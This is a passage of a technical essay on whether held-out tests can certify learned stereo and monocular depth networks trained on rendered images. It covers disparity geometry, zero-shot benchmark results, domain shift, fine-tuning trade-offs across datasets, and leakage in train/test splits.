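# Can Held-Out Tests Certify Learned Depth and Stereo Vision for Conditions Outside the Training Data?

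## Depth networks, synthetic training data and held-out tests

Depth estimation means working out from ordinary camera images how far each visible point is from the camera. Robots, driver-assistance systems and augmented-reality devices need these distances, and cameras cost far less than the laser scanners (LiDAR) that measure them directly. *Pseudo-LiDAR++* (You, Wang et al., 2019) puts the price of a 64-beam automotive scanner at around $75,000. Neural networks now do most depth estimation. A stereo network takes two images from cameras mounted side by side, and a monocular network takes a single image. Developers often train both kinds on computer-rendered images, which come with the exact distance of every pixel. They then measure the network's errors on held-out data, which are labelled images not used in training.

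Anyone who wants to put such a network into a vehicle has to decide how far the held-out score, measured on a few hundred images, supports a safety claim about every road the vehicle will drive on.

### From disparity to distance

Take two identical cameras that point in the same direction, a distance B apart (the baseline), each with focal length f, measured in pixels. A point at distance Z, offset sideways by X from the left camera, appears at horizontal position fX/Z in the left image and f(X − B)/Z in the right. The difference between the two positions is the disparity, d = fB/Z. Turned round, this gives the formula on which all stereo vision rests:

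Z = fB/d

Calibration supplies f and B, so the network only has to find d. It computes features for each pixel and compares the left image's features at position (x, y) with the right image's features at (x − d, y), for every candidate d. The similarity scores form the cost volume, which further layers turn into one disparity per pixel. Many recent designs then refine that estimate in repeated small steps. Matching fails where several candidates look equally good or the correct one is missing. *Geometry Reinforced Efficient Attention Tuning Equipped with Normals for Robust Stereo Matching* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual problem areas: blank surfaces, repetitive patterns, areas hidden from one camera, and shiny or transparent objects.

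Even a good match is off by some fraction of a pixel. Differentiating the formula gives the resulting error in distance, ΔZ = Z²Δd/(fB), where Δd is the disparity error. *Fisheye Stereo Vision* (2026) presents the equation in this form. For a given disparity error, the distance error therefore grows with the square of the distance.

Suppose f = 720 pixels and B = 0.54 m, which is close to the camera rig behind KITTI, the best-known driving benchmark. Then fB = 388.8, and a point 50 m away has a disparity of 388.8/50, or about 7.8 pixels. If the network's estimate is one pixel too large, the point moves to 44.3 m; if it is one pixel too small, to 57.4 m. The same calculation at other distances gives:

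| True distance | Disparity | Estimate if disparity is 1 px too large | Estimate if disparity is 1 px too small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 m | 77.8 px | 4.94 m | 5.07 m |
| 20 m | 19.4 px | 19.0 m | 21.1 m |
| 50 m | 7.8 px | 44.3 m | 57.4 m |
| 100 m | 3.9 px | 79.5 m | 134.6 m |

Underestimating disparity makes an obstacle seem farther away than it is, which is the dangerous direction of error for a braking system. It also produces a larger depth error than overestimating disparity by the same amount.

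You et al. point out that a network trained to minimise disparity error gives a disparity error the same weight at 5 m as at 50 m, although the resulting depth error is much larger at 50 m. Smoothing together neighbouring pixels with disparities of 85 and 86 moves a surface by a few centimetres, but smoothing disparities of 5 and 6 can move it by 10 m or more. They also found systematic errors on distant cars. The stereo method detected each car but placed the whole of it too near or too far, so averaging over the car's pixels would not have removed the error.

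### One camera instead of two

A single image contains no disparity. A toy car close to the lens and a real car down the road can produce the same picture, and better image quality would not show which one it is. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, a survey by Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), therefore separates metric depth, which is in metres, from relative depth, which is correct only up to an unknown multiplier and often an unknown offset. When both are unknown, if D is a valid answer, so is αD + β for any positive α. To get metres, a monocular network needs something else to fix the scale, such as the camera's focal length or training images from similar cameras.

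A single-image depth network uses cues learned from data in place of geometry. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) tested which cues mattered in MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI's street scenes. The network could plausibly use an object's size in the image or its vertical position. If an object's true height is H and its height in the image is h, its distance is Z = fH/h, where f is the camera's focal length. Alternatively, if the camera sits at height Y above a flat road and the object touches the road y pixels below the image centre, then Z = fY/y. They pasted cars into KITTI images and varied the two cues separately and together. When they changed both size and position, the estimated distance changed correctly. When they changed only the position, the estimate still followed, with a slight overestimate and more scatter. When they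 changed only the size, the estimate did not change.

So MonoDepth's output depended on where the car met the road, a cue that works only if the road is flat and the camera's height and angle are known. Relying on this cue also made the network miss some objects. When van Dijk and de Croon pasted in a fridge and a dog, neither of which appeared in the training set, the depth map showed flat road in their place. Ordinary KITTI test images would hardly have revealed these problems, because the cues agree in those images and they contain no fridges.

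MonoDepth's successors train on far more varied images but still depend on learned cues. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) found that visual illusions consistently mislead recent monocular models, and *The 3D Mirage* (2025) collected 468 texture illusions to test for false relief on surfaces with little real curvature. Some stereo networks now use these cues too. *TRUST-Stereo* (Sohrabipour, Feng and colleagues, 2026) feeds its stereo network features derived from a large monocular model because the cues help where matching is ambiguous, but the absolute scale still comes from fB/d.

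### Why the training images come from a renderer

Mayer, Ilg and colleagues (2018) argue in *What Makes Good Synthetic Training Data for Learning Disparity and Optical Flow* that the basic reason to render training data is that people can't enter the correct disparity of half a million pixels by hand, as they can label a photograph "cat". The alternative is to measure distance with a second instrument, which is laborious. To build KITTI, described in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun mounted a laser scanner next to the cameras on a station wagon. For each image they merged the scan with the five before and the five after it, projected the points into the picture, and deleted windows, fences and other ambiguous regions by hand. This gave them true disparities for about half of the pixels, in scenes where nothing moved.

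KITTI's 2015 edition does include moving cars, but their labels are approximate because they come from 3D car models fitted to the laser points. Other sensors have their own faults. Depth cameras, for instance, fail on glass, and *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) shows that networks trained on labels with such errors make similar mistakes.

A renderer avoids these problems because it has the position of every surface before it draws the picture. For *A Large Dataset to Train Convolutional Networks for Disparity, Optical Flow* (2015), Mayer, Ilg and colleagues modified the open-source graphics program Blender to output the 3D position of each visible point with each frame. The resulting dataset, usually called SceneFlow, is still the standard starting point for training stereo networks.

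Yang and colleagues point out that rendered images are too clean in colour and too orderly in layout, and that they cover only the types of scene somebody thought to build. They therefore trained a large network on 595,000 rendered images, used it to label 62 million real photographs, and trained the final networks on those photographs. *Lite Any Stereo V2* (2026) describes a similar order for stereo, with labelled synthetic pairs first and unlabelled real pairs afterwards. Both methods bring real photographs back into the training data, but without measured distances. Any systematic error in the first network's labels can pass to the next, and only a test against real measurements would expose it.

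The datasets that matter most in what follows are these:

- **SceneFlow** (training): more than 35,000 rendered stereo frames, showing objects on random flight paths, scenes from an animated film, and a street made to resemble KITTI.
- **KITTI** (testing): real driving scenes with laser ground truth, in a 2012 edition of 194 training and 195 test pairs and a 2015 edition of 200 and 200.
- **Middlebury** (testing): 15 training and 15 test pairs of high-resolution indoor scenes, as listed by Scharstein and Hirschmüller, in *Middlebury Stereo Evaluation*.
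- **ETH3D** (testing): 27 training and 20 test pairs in greyscale, indoors and outdoors.
- **Booster** (testing): 228 labelled indoor pairs with many shiny and transparent surfaces.
- **DrivingStereo** (testing): a large set of real driving scenes.

*DrivingStereo* (2019), the paper behind the last of these, already warned that networks with good benchmark results adapted unreliably to real driving, even though the best error rate on KITTI 2015 had fallen from 6.38% to 1.74% of pixels.

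### What gives a test score its meaning

Machine-learning developers divide labelled data into three parts. They fit the network's weights on the training set, compare versions and settings on the validation set, and use the test set once, to measure the version they chose. The final measurement needs separate images because choosing a version by its score on a set of images favours one that happens to suit those images, which makes its score on them too good.

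A held-out test can estimate how often a depth network will fail in use. Let P be the distribution of scenes that the network will meet, each with its true depth, and call an estimate a failure when its error exceeds a limit fixed beforehand. The failure rate R is the probability of a failure on a scene drawn from P. Suppose we draw n test scenes independently from P, run the finished network on them, and compute the share of failures. On average that share equals R, and its typical distance from R shrinks as n grows. This is true however the network works, and whether it was trained on flying chairs or real streets. But the test scenes must be drawn independently from P itself, and they must not have been used to build or choose the network.

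Depth benchmarks seldom meet these conditions in full. KITTI's cameras took ten images a second, so at 50 km/h successive frames lie 1.4 m apart and show nearly the same scene, which makes them far from independent draws. Geiger and colleagues avoided this problem in the stereo benchmark, but the images they chose are not a sample from P. To get as much variety as possible, they grouped their images into 400 clusters by layout and motion and took the image nearest the centre of each. They then removed badly lit scenes such as tunnels, which left 389 pairs. This is a sensible way to build a benchmark, but it counts a rare layout as much as a common one, so the average over the set does not estimate the failure rate on an ordinary drive, even in the same city.

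Held-out tests also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. Mayer and colleagues reserved 3,055 object models and a separate set of textures for the test set of SceneFlow's largest part. Even the object categories differ from those in training, but the renderer and the random flight paths are the same, so this is an in-domain test. A zero-shot test uses a dataset that the network was not trained or fine-tuned on. Sohrabipour and colleagues follow what is now common practice by training on SceneFlow alone, or on 1.4 million synthetic pairs from several sources, and testing on KITTI, ETH3D and Middlebury. Their larger training mix includes Virtual KITTI 2, a rendered copy of KITTI's streets. A test can therefore count as zero-shot even if the developers chose the training data with the test dataset in mind.

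### Kinds of domain shift

A domain shift is a difference between the distribution of the test scenes and that of the scenes encountered in use. It takes several forms, which need different remedies.

The inputs may look different while the geometry stays the same. A rendered street and a photograph of a real one can have identical depth maps, but the photograph has sensor noise, uneven colour and clutter. Most research on synthetic-to-real transfer deals with this kind of difference.

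A change in how often conditions occur is easier to overlook, because each image may look familiar. Suppose a network fails on 1% of daylight images and 20% of tunnel images (invented figures). On a route where a tenth of the images come from tunnels and the rest are in daylight, it fails on 2.9%. A test set with a smaller share of tunnel images underestimates this rate, but an engineer who knows the failure rate for each condition can reweight the results to match the route. This is impossible if the test set has no tunnel images, as in KITTI's 2012 stereo benchmark, because the test then provides no failure rate for tunnels.

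The relation between image and depth can also change, so that the same visual cue corresponds to a different distance. This happens when the camera tilts and a monocular network relies on vertical position to estimate depth. Van Dijk and de Croon imitated a tilt of two to three degrees by cropping KITTI images higher or lower, then compared the true shift of the horizon with the shift implied by MonoDepth's depth map. A slope of 1 between the two would have meant that the network fully corrected for the tilt, but they measured 0.71. On unaltered images, with only the car's natural pitching, the slope was 0.60. The estimated distances to obstacles also changed with the tilt. Testing on more images from the original camera position would not have revealed this.

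### Two senses of certifying

"Certify" has two meanings here, and people often switch between them when arguing about held-out tests. A statistical certificate is a statement about a number, such as "with 95% confidence, the failure rate is below 1% for daytime images from a given camera rig in a given city." It is calculated from the test data and holds only for the specified distribution. Certification is a formal decision by an authority or assessor that a system meets set safety requirements within a written list of operating conditions (the operational design domain, or ODD). A certificate can be part of the evidence for that decision, but someone still has to judge whether the specified distribution matches the listed conditions and whether a 1% failure rate is tolerable.

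The network of Sohrabipour and colleagues, trained on 1.4 million synthetic pairs, gets 3.49% of pixels wrong on KITTI 2015, a dataset it did not train on. With enough data and a careful enough test, can a held-out result like this support a claim that such a network is safe to use? Does any part of that claim extend to conditions the test did not sample?

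## What happens when models trained on rendered images meet real ones

Stereo researchers have tested synthetic-to-real transfer in much the same way since about 2019, so several generations of networks can be compared. Over that time, the error on some real datasets has fallen more than tenfold. The results also include repeated cases of networks that did well on held-out rendered images but badly on real ones.

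### The zero-shot protocol

Researchers usually train the network on SceneFlow's rendered images alone. *Iterative Geometry Encoding Volume for Stereo Matching* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trained its network, IGEV-Stereo, on 35,454 rendered pairs, kept 4,370 others for the in-domain test, and then ran the network on real images without further training. *Neural Markov Random Field for Stereo Matching* (Guan, Wang and Liu, 2024) also trained every network in its comparison only on SceneFlow, then tested each on KITTI without changing its weights.

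The real images normally come from the 436 pairs that both KITTI editions, Middlebury and ETH3D publish for training, because their true disparities are public. Models are not trained on these pairs in this protocol, so the pairs can serve as test data.

The score is the share of pixels whose disparity is wrong by more than a set amount: 3 pixels on KITTI, 2 on Middlebury and 1 on ETH3D. Under D1, KITTI's standard measure, the error must also exceed 5% of the true disparity. For SceneFlow, most papers instead report the end-point error, which is the average disparity error in pixels.

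Image resolution and the pixel mask can both change these percentages without any change in the network. Halving an image's width halves every disparity error in pixels, while the threshold stays the same. *Domain-invariant Stereo Matching Networks* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) reports that its network, DSMNet, gets 21.8% of Middlebury pixels wrong at full resolution, 13.8% at half and 8.1% at quarter. The pixel mask determines whether points hidden from the second camera count. *WAFT-Stereo* (Wang and Deng, 2026) reports that its best network trained on synthetic data has an error of 2.19% on quarter-resolution Middlebury with hidden points and 1.27% without them.

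Even with both settings fixed, papers report different scores for the same network. PSMNet, a well-known network from 2018, has an ETH3D error of 23.8% in the table of Zhang, Qi and colleagues and 10.2% in that of Xu and colleagues. Differences in training or evaluation must account for the gap, so each comparison of real-image scores below uses a single paper's table unless otherwise noted.

### Held-out SceneFlow scores as predictors

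The early results were poor. The real-image columns here come from Zhang, Qi and colleagues, with Middlebury at half resolution. The SceneFlow column comes from Xu and colleagues. SGM is a hand-designed matching algorithm from 2008 that is not trained on data.

| Method | SceneFlow error (px) | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SGM | – | 7.1% | 7.6% | 25.2% | 12.9% |
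| GwcNet | 0.76 | 20.2% | 22.7% | 34.2% | 30.1% |
| GANet | 0.84 | 10.1% | 11.7% | 20.3% | 14.1% |
| PSMNet | 1.09 | 15.1% | 16.3% | 25.1% | 23.8% |
| DSMNet | – | 6.2% | 6.5% | 13.8% | 6.2% |

Of the three networks with a listed SceneFlow score, GwcNet had the lowest error on SceneFlow and the highest on every real dataset. All three did worse than SGM on KITTI and ETH3D. The SceneFlow and real-image figures come from separately trained copies of each network, so small differences mean little, but GwcNet's KITTI error is about twice GANet's.

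The iterative networks RAFT-Stereo (2021) and IGEV-Stereo transferred much better. RAFT-Stereo starts from a disparity of zero everywhere, and IGEV-Stereo from a rough first estimate. In Xu and colleagues' own comparison, the half-resolution Middlebury error falls from 15.8% for PSMNet to 8.7% for RAFT-Stereo and 7.1% for IGEV-Stereo. *FoundationStereo*, by Wen, Trepte and colleagues, shows that the in-domain score was still a poor way to rank the newer networks. All five networks below were trained only on SceneFlow. The SceneFlow errors also come from *FoundationStereo*, except RAFT-Stereo's, which Xu and colleagues measured.

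| Network | SceneFlow error (px) | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury (half) | ETH3D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0.61 | 4.7% | 5.5% | 12.6% | 3.3% |
| IGEV-Stereo | 0.47 | 5.2% | 5.7% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| NMRF | 0.45 | 4.2% | 5.1% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Selective-IGEV | 0.44 | 4.5% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 5.7% |
| FoundationStereo | 0.34 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |

Among the four models other than FoundationStereo, RAFT-Stereo has the worst SceneFlow score and the best ETH3D score, while Selective-IGEV has the best SceneFlow score and the worst ETH3D score. All four are within 0.6 percentage points of each other on KITTI 2015, although RAFT-Stereo's SceneFlow error is almost 40% higher than Selective-IGEV's.

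FoundationStereo is best in every column, so the in-domain score has some value. *STEREOFLOW* (2026) is similar. Its SceneFlow error is 23% lower than that of an earlier network, DEFOM-Stereo, and its zero-shot errors are also lower, by 6% on KITTI 2012, 20% on KITTI 2015, 27% on Middlebury and 26% on ETH3D. A large in-domain improvement often brings some improvement on real images, but its size is not enough to predict how much, and networks with similar SceneFlow scores can rank in the opposite order on real images.

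These averages also don't show how the errors are distributed. Xiao and Zhao (2024), in *Rectified Iterative Disparity for Stereo Matching*, ran a SceneFlow-trained IGEV-Stereo on Middlebury and recorded its errors across the refinement steps. About 84% of the disparity values were within 1 pixel of the truth, and 5.6% were off by more than 5 pixels. Of the values that were off by more than 3 pixels, about 70% were off by more than 5. The network was thus mostly accurate but badly wrong in a few places, which suggests looking for causes tied to particular image content.

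### Colour and texture

Zhang, Qi and colleagues plotted the features that SceneFlow-trained networks compare when matching, and found that these features follow local contrast, edges and texture. On KITTI images the features were noisy, which caused wrong matches.

Batch normalisation, a standard component, causes part of the trouble. During training, this layer records the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each feature over the training images. In use, it replaces each feature value x with (x − μ)/σ, using those recorded values. As an invented example, suppose a feature had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 on SceneFlow but has mean 14 and standard deviation 4 on a real camera's images. The later layers were trained on values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but they now receive values with mean 2 and standard deviation 2.

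Computing μ and σ afresh for each image removes that offset. But the length of each pixel's feature vector still varies between datasets, which affects the similarity scores used for matching. Zhang, Qi and colleagues therefore also scaled every pixel's vector to a standard length. This change alone cut their network's error from 30.3% to 27.1% on Middlebury and from 9.4% to 7.9% on KITTI. They then added filters that pool information over long distances in the image, so that the features depend less on local texture, and the errors fell to 21.8% and 6.5%. The same two changes cut PSMNet's KITTI error from 16.3% to 8.5%. The training images were the same throughout, so a good part of the transfer error came from how the networks processed images rather than from anything missing in SceneFlow.

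*A Survey on Deep Stereo Matching in the Twenties* (2024) describes other ways to make networks less dependent on the renderer. FCStereo adds a training penalty when matching pixels in the left and right images have different features. GraftNet uses features from a network already trained on other data. ITSA and HVT target shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a superficial pattern that happens to predict disparity in the rendered images. HVT does this by varying the look of the training images. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, training RAFT-Stereo with HVT reduces its error from 12.6% to 10.4% on Middlebury and from 4.7% to 3.7% on KITTI 2012.

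Matching-space networks go further and keep colour out of the learned layers. Their input is a set of similarity scores from conventional matching formulas, which depend less on a renderer's colours than raw pixels do. However, the network then cannot use any information about the scene that the colours contain.

Most developers also apply simpler augmentation during training, such as random changes of brightness and colour, but it has limits. *ZeroStereo* (2025), which builds training pairs from single images, retrained a competing version of RAFT-Stereo with ZeroStereo's augmentation, and this did not improve the results. The advantage of ZeroStereo's own networks must therefore come at least partly from the training pairs.

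### An unfamiliar range of disparities

Disparity depends on a rig's focal length and baseline as well as on depth (d = fB/Z), so the same street produces different disparities on different rigs. Many networks search disparities only up to a fixed maximum, often 192 pixels. With KITTI's cameras (fB ≈ 389), a point reaches that limit at about 2 m, which hardly matters for driving. A rig with a 1.5 m baseline and twice the focal length in pixels, as a higher-resolution sensor would give, has an fB of 2,160, and every point nearer than 11.25 m exceeds the limit. The correct disparity for those points is not among the network's candidates, however realistic its training images were.

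Training can also impose the limit if it doesn't supervise the network on larger disparities. *ZeroStereo* trained two versions of an IGEV-based network, and for the second it extended the range of supervised disparities to match RAFT-Stereo's. The error fell from 29.5% to 18.8% on the hardest test and changed much less on the others.

Synthetic datasets have seldom varied the camera. Wen and colleagues list eight widely used ones, of which seven keep all camera parameters constant and the eighth varies everything but the baseline. Zhang, Qi and colleagues rendered 20,000 extra pairs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with three focal lengths and five baselines from 0.2 to 1.5 m. Adding these pairs to SceneFlow cut DSMNet's error on KITTI 2015 from 6.5% to 4.1%, and PSMNet's from 16.3% to 11.0%. DSMNet's error fell only from 13.8% to 13.6% on half-resolution Middlebury and from 6.2%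 to 6.0% on ETH3D. The added pairs introduced street scenes and varied cameras together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. But the gain was nearly confined to KITTI's street scenes, so scene content probably explains much of it.

Large disparities are hard even inside the permitted range. *IGEV++* (2024) still called them an open challenge, alongside ambiguous surfaces. A network that starts from zero and corrects itself in small steps may need many steps to reach a disparity of several hundred pixels, and its estimates for some pixels stall before they get there. Wang and Deng replaced the first step with a coarse choice among 40 disparity values spread between 0 and 800 pixels. This reduced the average error after the first step from 2.88 to 1.80 pixels on ETH3D points with disparities above 50 pixels.

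Fast networks have a related weakness. They estimate disparity on a small copy of the image, then search only a narrow window around that estimate at each finer scale. If the coarse estimate is so far off that the right match falls outside the window, no later step can find it. When Sohrabipour and colleagues trained their network on SceneFlow, this happened at 0.5% of points on KITTI 2015, 2.7% on ETH3D and 4.1% on Middlebury. Adding a module that predicts when the estimate is unreliable and shifts the window lowered these shares to 0.3%, 1.4% and 2.7%.

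### Surfaces without a reliable match

A mirror is harder to match correctly than a blank wall because the reflected scene gives a consistent match at the wrong distance. A window can produce one match for the glass and another for the room behind it. According to Wen and colleagues, SceneFlow contains no reflections, so training on it provides no examples of them.

Training on real images does not eliminate errors on reflective surfaces. After fine-tuning on KITTI, Xu and colleagues' IGEV-Stereo gets 1.12% of visible pixels wrong on the KITTI 2012 test set, but 4.35% in reflective regions.

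Monocular networks can help somewhat here because they use the surrounding scene to identify a blank area as a wall. FoundationStereo takes features from Depth Anything V2, a monocular network that Yang and colleagues trained on millions of real photographs, and combines them with ordinary stereo features before matching. In a test with 100,000 training pairs, adding this component alone reduced the Middlebury error from 2.48% to 2.21%. The component's weights have to stay frozen. When Wen and colleagues let training on rendered images change them, the full network's error doubled from 1.97% to 3.94%. Through this component, the stereo network has also learned indirectly from real photographs, some of which may resemble the test images.

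More varied rendering made a larger difference. Wen and colleagues built a dataset of about one million image pairs that randomly varied the baseline, focal length, lighting and objects, and included reflections and low-texture surfaces. Adding it to the existing public training datasets cut the Middlebury error from 2.34% to 1.15%.

To clean this dataset, Wen and colleagues trained a first network, ran it on the rendered pairs, and replaced every pair on which more than 60% of pixels were off by over 2 pixels. The discarded images had heavily repeated textures, reflections everywhere or plain colour under poor light. Removing pairs that may have no recoverable answer is reasonable for training, but a held-out portion of the cleaned dataset would contain few of the kinds of scenes on which the first network failed, and real buildings have glass lobbies and white corridors. They also name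 the small number of transparent objects as a limitation.

### Where transfer stands in 2025 and 2026

Three recent networks show what training on large synthetic datasets has achieved. All figures below are zero-shot and exclude hidden points. The results for FoundationStereo and WAFT-Stereo come from Wang and Deng, except the half-resolution Middlebury figure, which is Wen and colleagues' own. The results for TRUST-Stereo come from Sohrabipour and colleagues.

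| Network | Training pairs | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | ETH3D | Middlebury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FoundationStereo | about 1 million new rendered pairs, plus public datasets | 2.30% | 2.80% | 0.50% | 1.1% (half), 1.30% (quarter) |
| WAFT-Stereo, large version | 7.7 million rendered | 2.46% | 2.80% | 0.47% | 1.27% (quarter) |
| TRUST-Stereo | 1.4 million rendered | 3.20% | 3.49% | 2.13% | 6.79% (half) |

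FoundationStereo's training data include InStereo2K, a set of about 2,000 real indoor pairs, so its results are zero-shot for these test sets but not purely synthetic-to-real. It takes about 0.7 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 10 m. TRUST-Stereo takes about 0.05 seconds but has higher errors. Networks fast enough for a vehicle are generally less accurate than those with the best published scores, so those scores shouldn't be used as evidence of how well the faster networks perform.

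Wang and Deng's WAFT-Stereo shifts the right image's features by the current disparity estimate and compares them directly with the left image's, which is much faster than using a cost volume. On ETH3D's official test set, its best version gets 0.89% of visible pixels wrong by more than half a pixel, compared with 2.31% for zero-shot FoundationStereo, a reduction of 61%. At the 1-pixel threshold, the figures are 0.28% and 1.52%, a reduction of 81%.

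On the 27 ETH3D pairs in the table above, WAFT-Stereo's error at the same 1-pixel threshold is only 6% lower than FoundationStereo's (0.47% against 0.50%). FoundationStereo's error is three times as high on the 20 pairs of the official test set as on these 27, while WAFT-Stereo's is lower on the 20. A headline figure such as 81% therefore depends heavily on which few scenes are in the test. When Wang and Deng trained WAFT-Stereo on the same public datasets as one version of FoundationStereo, the two networks' ETH3D errors were almost equal, at 0.52% and 0.50%. WAFT-Stereo's advantage over FoundationStereo is mostly speed and additional data.

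The amount and variety of training data matter far more to some designs than to others. Sohrabipour and colleagues' comparison of fast networks lists a small version of WAFT-Stereo with an error of 71.10% on ETH3D and 16.60% on KITTI 2015. Wang and Deng report the same figures for the network when it is trained only on SceneFlow. Trained on 7.7 million pairs, it has errors of 0.76% and 3.08%. BridgeDepth's ETH3D error was 1.08% with SceneFlow alone and 0.71% with the larger set. Wang and Deng attribute their network's failure to overfitting to SceneFlow's peculiarities, and argue that results from SceneFlow-only training may misrepresent what a design can do. That is a fair point about ranking designs, but someone deploying a network needs the error of the weights they will use, and for the SceneFlow-only weights that was 71.10% on ETH3D.

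The same small network, trained on SceneFlow alone, got only 6.61% of quarter-resolution Middlebury pixels wrong. A good result on one real dataset evidently does not guarantee a good result on another. Sohrabipour and colleagues found another example when they compared two ways of transferring knowledge from a large network to a small one. The resulting networks were practically tied on KITTI 2015, with errors of 5.71% and 5.78%, but on ETH3D the first had an error of 24.80% and the second 8.79%.

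Synthetic training has caught up with real training data on ETH3D, where WAFT-Stereo's 0.89% error at the half-pixel threshold is the best on the public leaderboard, ahead of networks fine-tuned on real images. On the KITTI 2015 test set, however, the large WAFT-Stereo's error over all pixels falls from 2.88% without KITTI data to 1.28% after fine-tuning on it. Developers who want the best result for a particular camera and place therefore still have a strong reason to fine-tune.

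### What fine-tuning does to other domains

Zhang, Li and colleagues, in *Robust Synthetic-to-Real Transfer for Stereo Matching*, measured how much accuracy a model loses on other datasets in exchange for that improvement. They took IGEV-Stereo with its SceneFlow weights and trained it further on one real dataset, either KITTI for 50,000 steps or Booster, which has indoor scenes full of glass and mirrors, for 25,000 steps. They then tested it on that dataset and on others.

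In one version the network learned from the measured disparities. In another it learned from pseudo-labels, the disparities that the original SceneFlow-trained network had predicted for the same real images. The last row for each dataset shows a combined method, DKT. Errors are the percentage of pixels whose predicted disparity is off by more than 3 pixels on KITTI, 2 on Middlebury and Booster, and 1 on ETH3D.

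| Fine-tuned on | Labels | KITTI 2012 | KITTI 2015 | Middlebury | ETH3D | Booster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KITTI | no fine-tuning | 7.00 | 5.37 | 7.06 | 3.61 | 17.62 |
| KITTI | measured | 1.94 | 1.36 | 12.23 | 23.88 | 18.43 |
| KITTI | pseudo-labels | 5.18 | 4.37 | 7.01 | 3.34 | 16.15 |
| KITTI | DKT | 1.98 | 1.39 | 7.11 | 3.64 | 15.51 |
| Booster | no fine-tuning | 5.13 | 6.04 | 7.06 | 3.61 | 19.49 |
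| Booster | measured | 52.30 | 55.44 | 19.78 | 93.31 | 12.88 |
| Booster | pseudo-labels | 4.64 | 5.65 | 6.14 | 3.56 | 16.74 |
| Booster | DKT | 3.49 | 4.71 | 6.61 | 2.60 | 12.63 |

(The starting errors on KITTI and Booster differ between the two halves, presumably because Zhang, Li and colleagues held back only part of a dataset for testing when they trained on the rest.)

Fine-tuning on KITTI with measured labels reduced KITTI errors by about three-quarters, but the error rose from 3.61% to 23.88% on ETH3D and from 7.06% to 12.23% on Middlebury. The error on Booster hardly changed. Fine-tuning on Booster reduced the error there by a third, but the network then got more than half the pixels wrong on KITTI's street scenes. With pseudo-labels, the error on the target dataset fell by less, while errors on the other datasets stayed level or fell slightly.

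Zhang, Li and colleagues investigated why training on accurate labels harmed the network more than training on its own predictions, called pseudo-labels. They divided the labelled pixels into a consistent group, where the measured disparity and the pseudo-label differed by less than 3 pixels, and an inconsistent group, where they differed by more, usually because the original network had been wrong. Training on only the measured labels of the inconsistent group made the network much worse. After such training on KITTI, its error was 22.01% even on KITTI 2015, and 69.88% on ETH3D. The inconsistent pixels contain what the network has yet to learn, but training on them without enough consistent pixels makes it lose what it had already learned.

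Zhang, Li and colleagues kept only the KITTI pixels where the measured labels and pseudo-labels agreed to within 1 pixel (the consistent group), and trained once with each kind of label. The ETH3D error was 11.76% after training on the measured labels and 3.69% after training on the pseudo-labels. Because the images and pixels were identical, the experiment shows that these small label differences are enough to cause the higher error. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute it to the network overfitting to fine details of the measured labels, but the experiment doesn't show which details are responsible.

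DKT uses both findings. It keeps two extra copies of the network during fine-tuning. One is frozen in its original state and supplies pseudo-labels, while the other's weights slowly follow those of the network in training. Where the second copy's prediction differs from the measured label by 3 pixels or more, DKT sometimes drops the label, and more often when such pixels make up a large share of the image. Where the difference is smaller, it blends the label with the second copy's prediction, staying within 1 pixel of the measured value. It also discards pseudo-labels where the two copies disagree. The resulting network is about as accurate on the target dataset as one trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and it keeps its accuracy on other data.

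The damage also appears in models trained by other laboratories. Zhang, Li and colleagues downloaded the weights that other researchers had released with their KITTI leaderboard entries and tested them on ETH3D. With these weights, PSMNet had an error of 88.87% and RAFT-Stereo had an error of 40.43%, compared with 2.29% for RAFT-Stereo's SceneFlow-trained weights.

A held-out KITTI test correctly identifies the fine-tuned network as the better choice for a vehicle that will only use KITTI's cameras on streets like KITTI's. But the test doesn't reveal that performance has collapsed in other places, because the KITTI score improves while the collapse happens. Zero-shot results obtained before fine-tuning don't reveal it either, since they describe weights that are no longer in use. On the KITTI 2015 leaderboard, ordinary IGEV-Stereo has an error of 1.59% and the DKT version 1.72%. A developer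 who chose by that score would pick the ordinary version, which gets 24.28% of ETH3D's pixels wrong, over the DKT version, which gets 4.23% wrong.

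## How test data are split off and how they come to choose the model

When developers use held-out scores to choose which version of a network goes into use, as in the IGEV-Stereo example, they use the same images to select the network and to measure it. The meaning of a held-out score therefore depends on how they divided their labelled images and on the choices they made with the held-out part.

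### What each kind of split holds out

The simplest method is to shuffle all the images and set some aside for testing. With video, this leaves near-copies of the test images in the training set. Suppose a developer sets aside a random 20% of the frames from a drive. The chance that both neighbours of a test frame are also test frames is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so 96% of the test frames have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. That neighbour shows the same parked cars and house fronts at almost the same distances. A network with millions of weights can fit the distances of those objects, which lowers its error on the test frames but doesn't help on a new street. The test score therefore overstates how well the network would perform there.

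In *EMCStereo*, Lin, Xue and colleagues (2026) rendered 5,520 stereo pairs of 115 simulated trees for branch-pruning robots. They split the pairs at random into 4,416 for training, 552 for validation and 552 for testing. Each tree appears in 48 pairs on average, about 38 of them in the training set, so practically every tree in the test set is also in the training set. Lin and colleagues disclose this and describe their test as one of new viewpoints on known trees. They plan to release a split that puts different trees in each set, but have not yet measured how far the test error of 1.31 pixels would rise on trees the network has never seen.

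Keeping only every fifth or tenth frame does not solve the problem, because the remaining frames still show the same place. Holding out whole recordings is better, but two recordings can also show the same place. In *RealSynCol*, Lena, Milesi and colleagues (2026) rendered 28,130 frames from CT scans of ten patients' colons to train depth networks for colonoscopy. Their virtual camera travelled through each colon once in each direction, so a split by recording could put one pass in the training set and the return pass in the test set. They avoided this by splitting by patient, keeping both passes through one colon for testing. For a car, the equivalent is a split by street or city. However, all 1,722 test frames come from a single colon, so the test cannot show how the error varies between patients.

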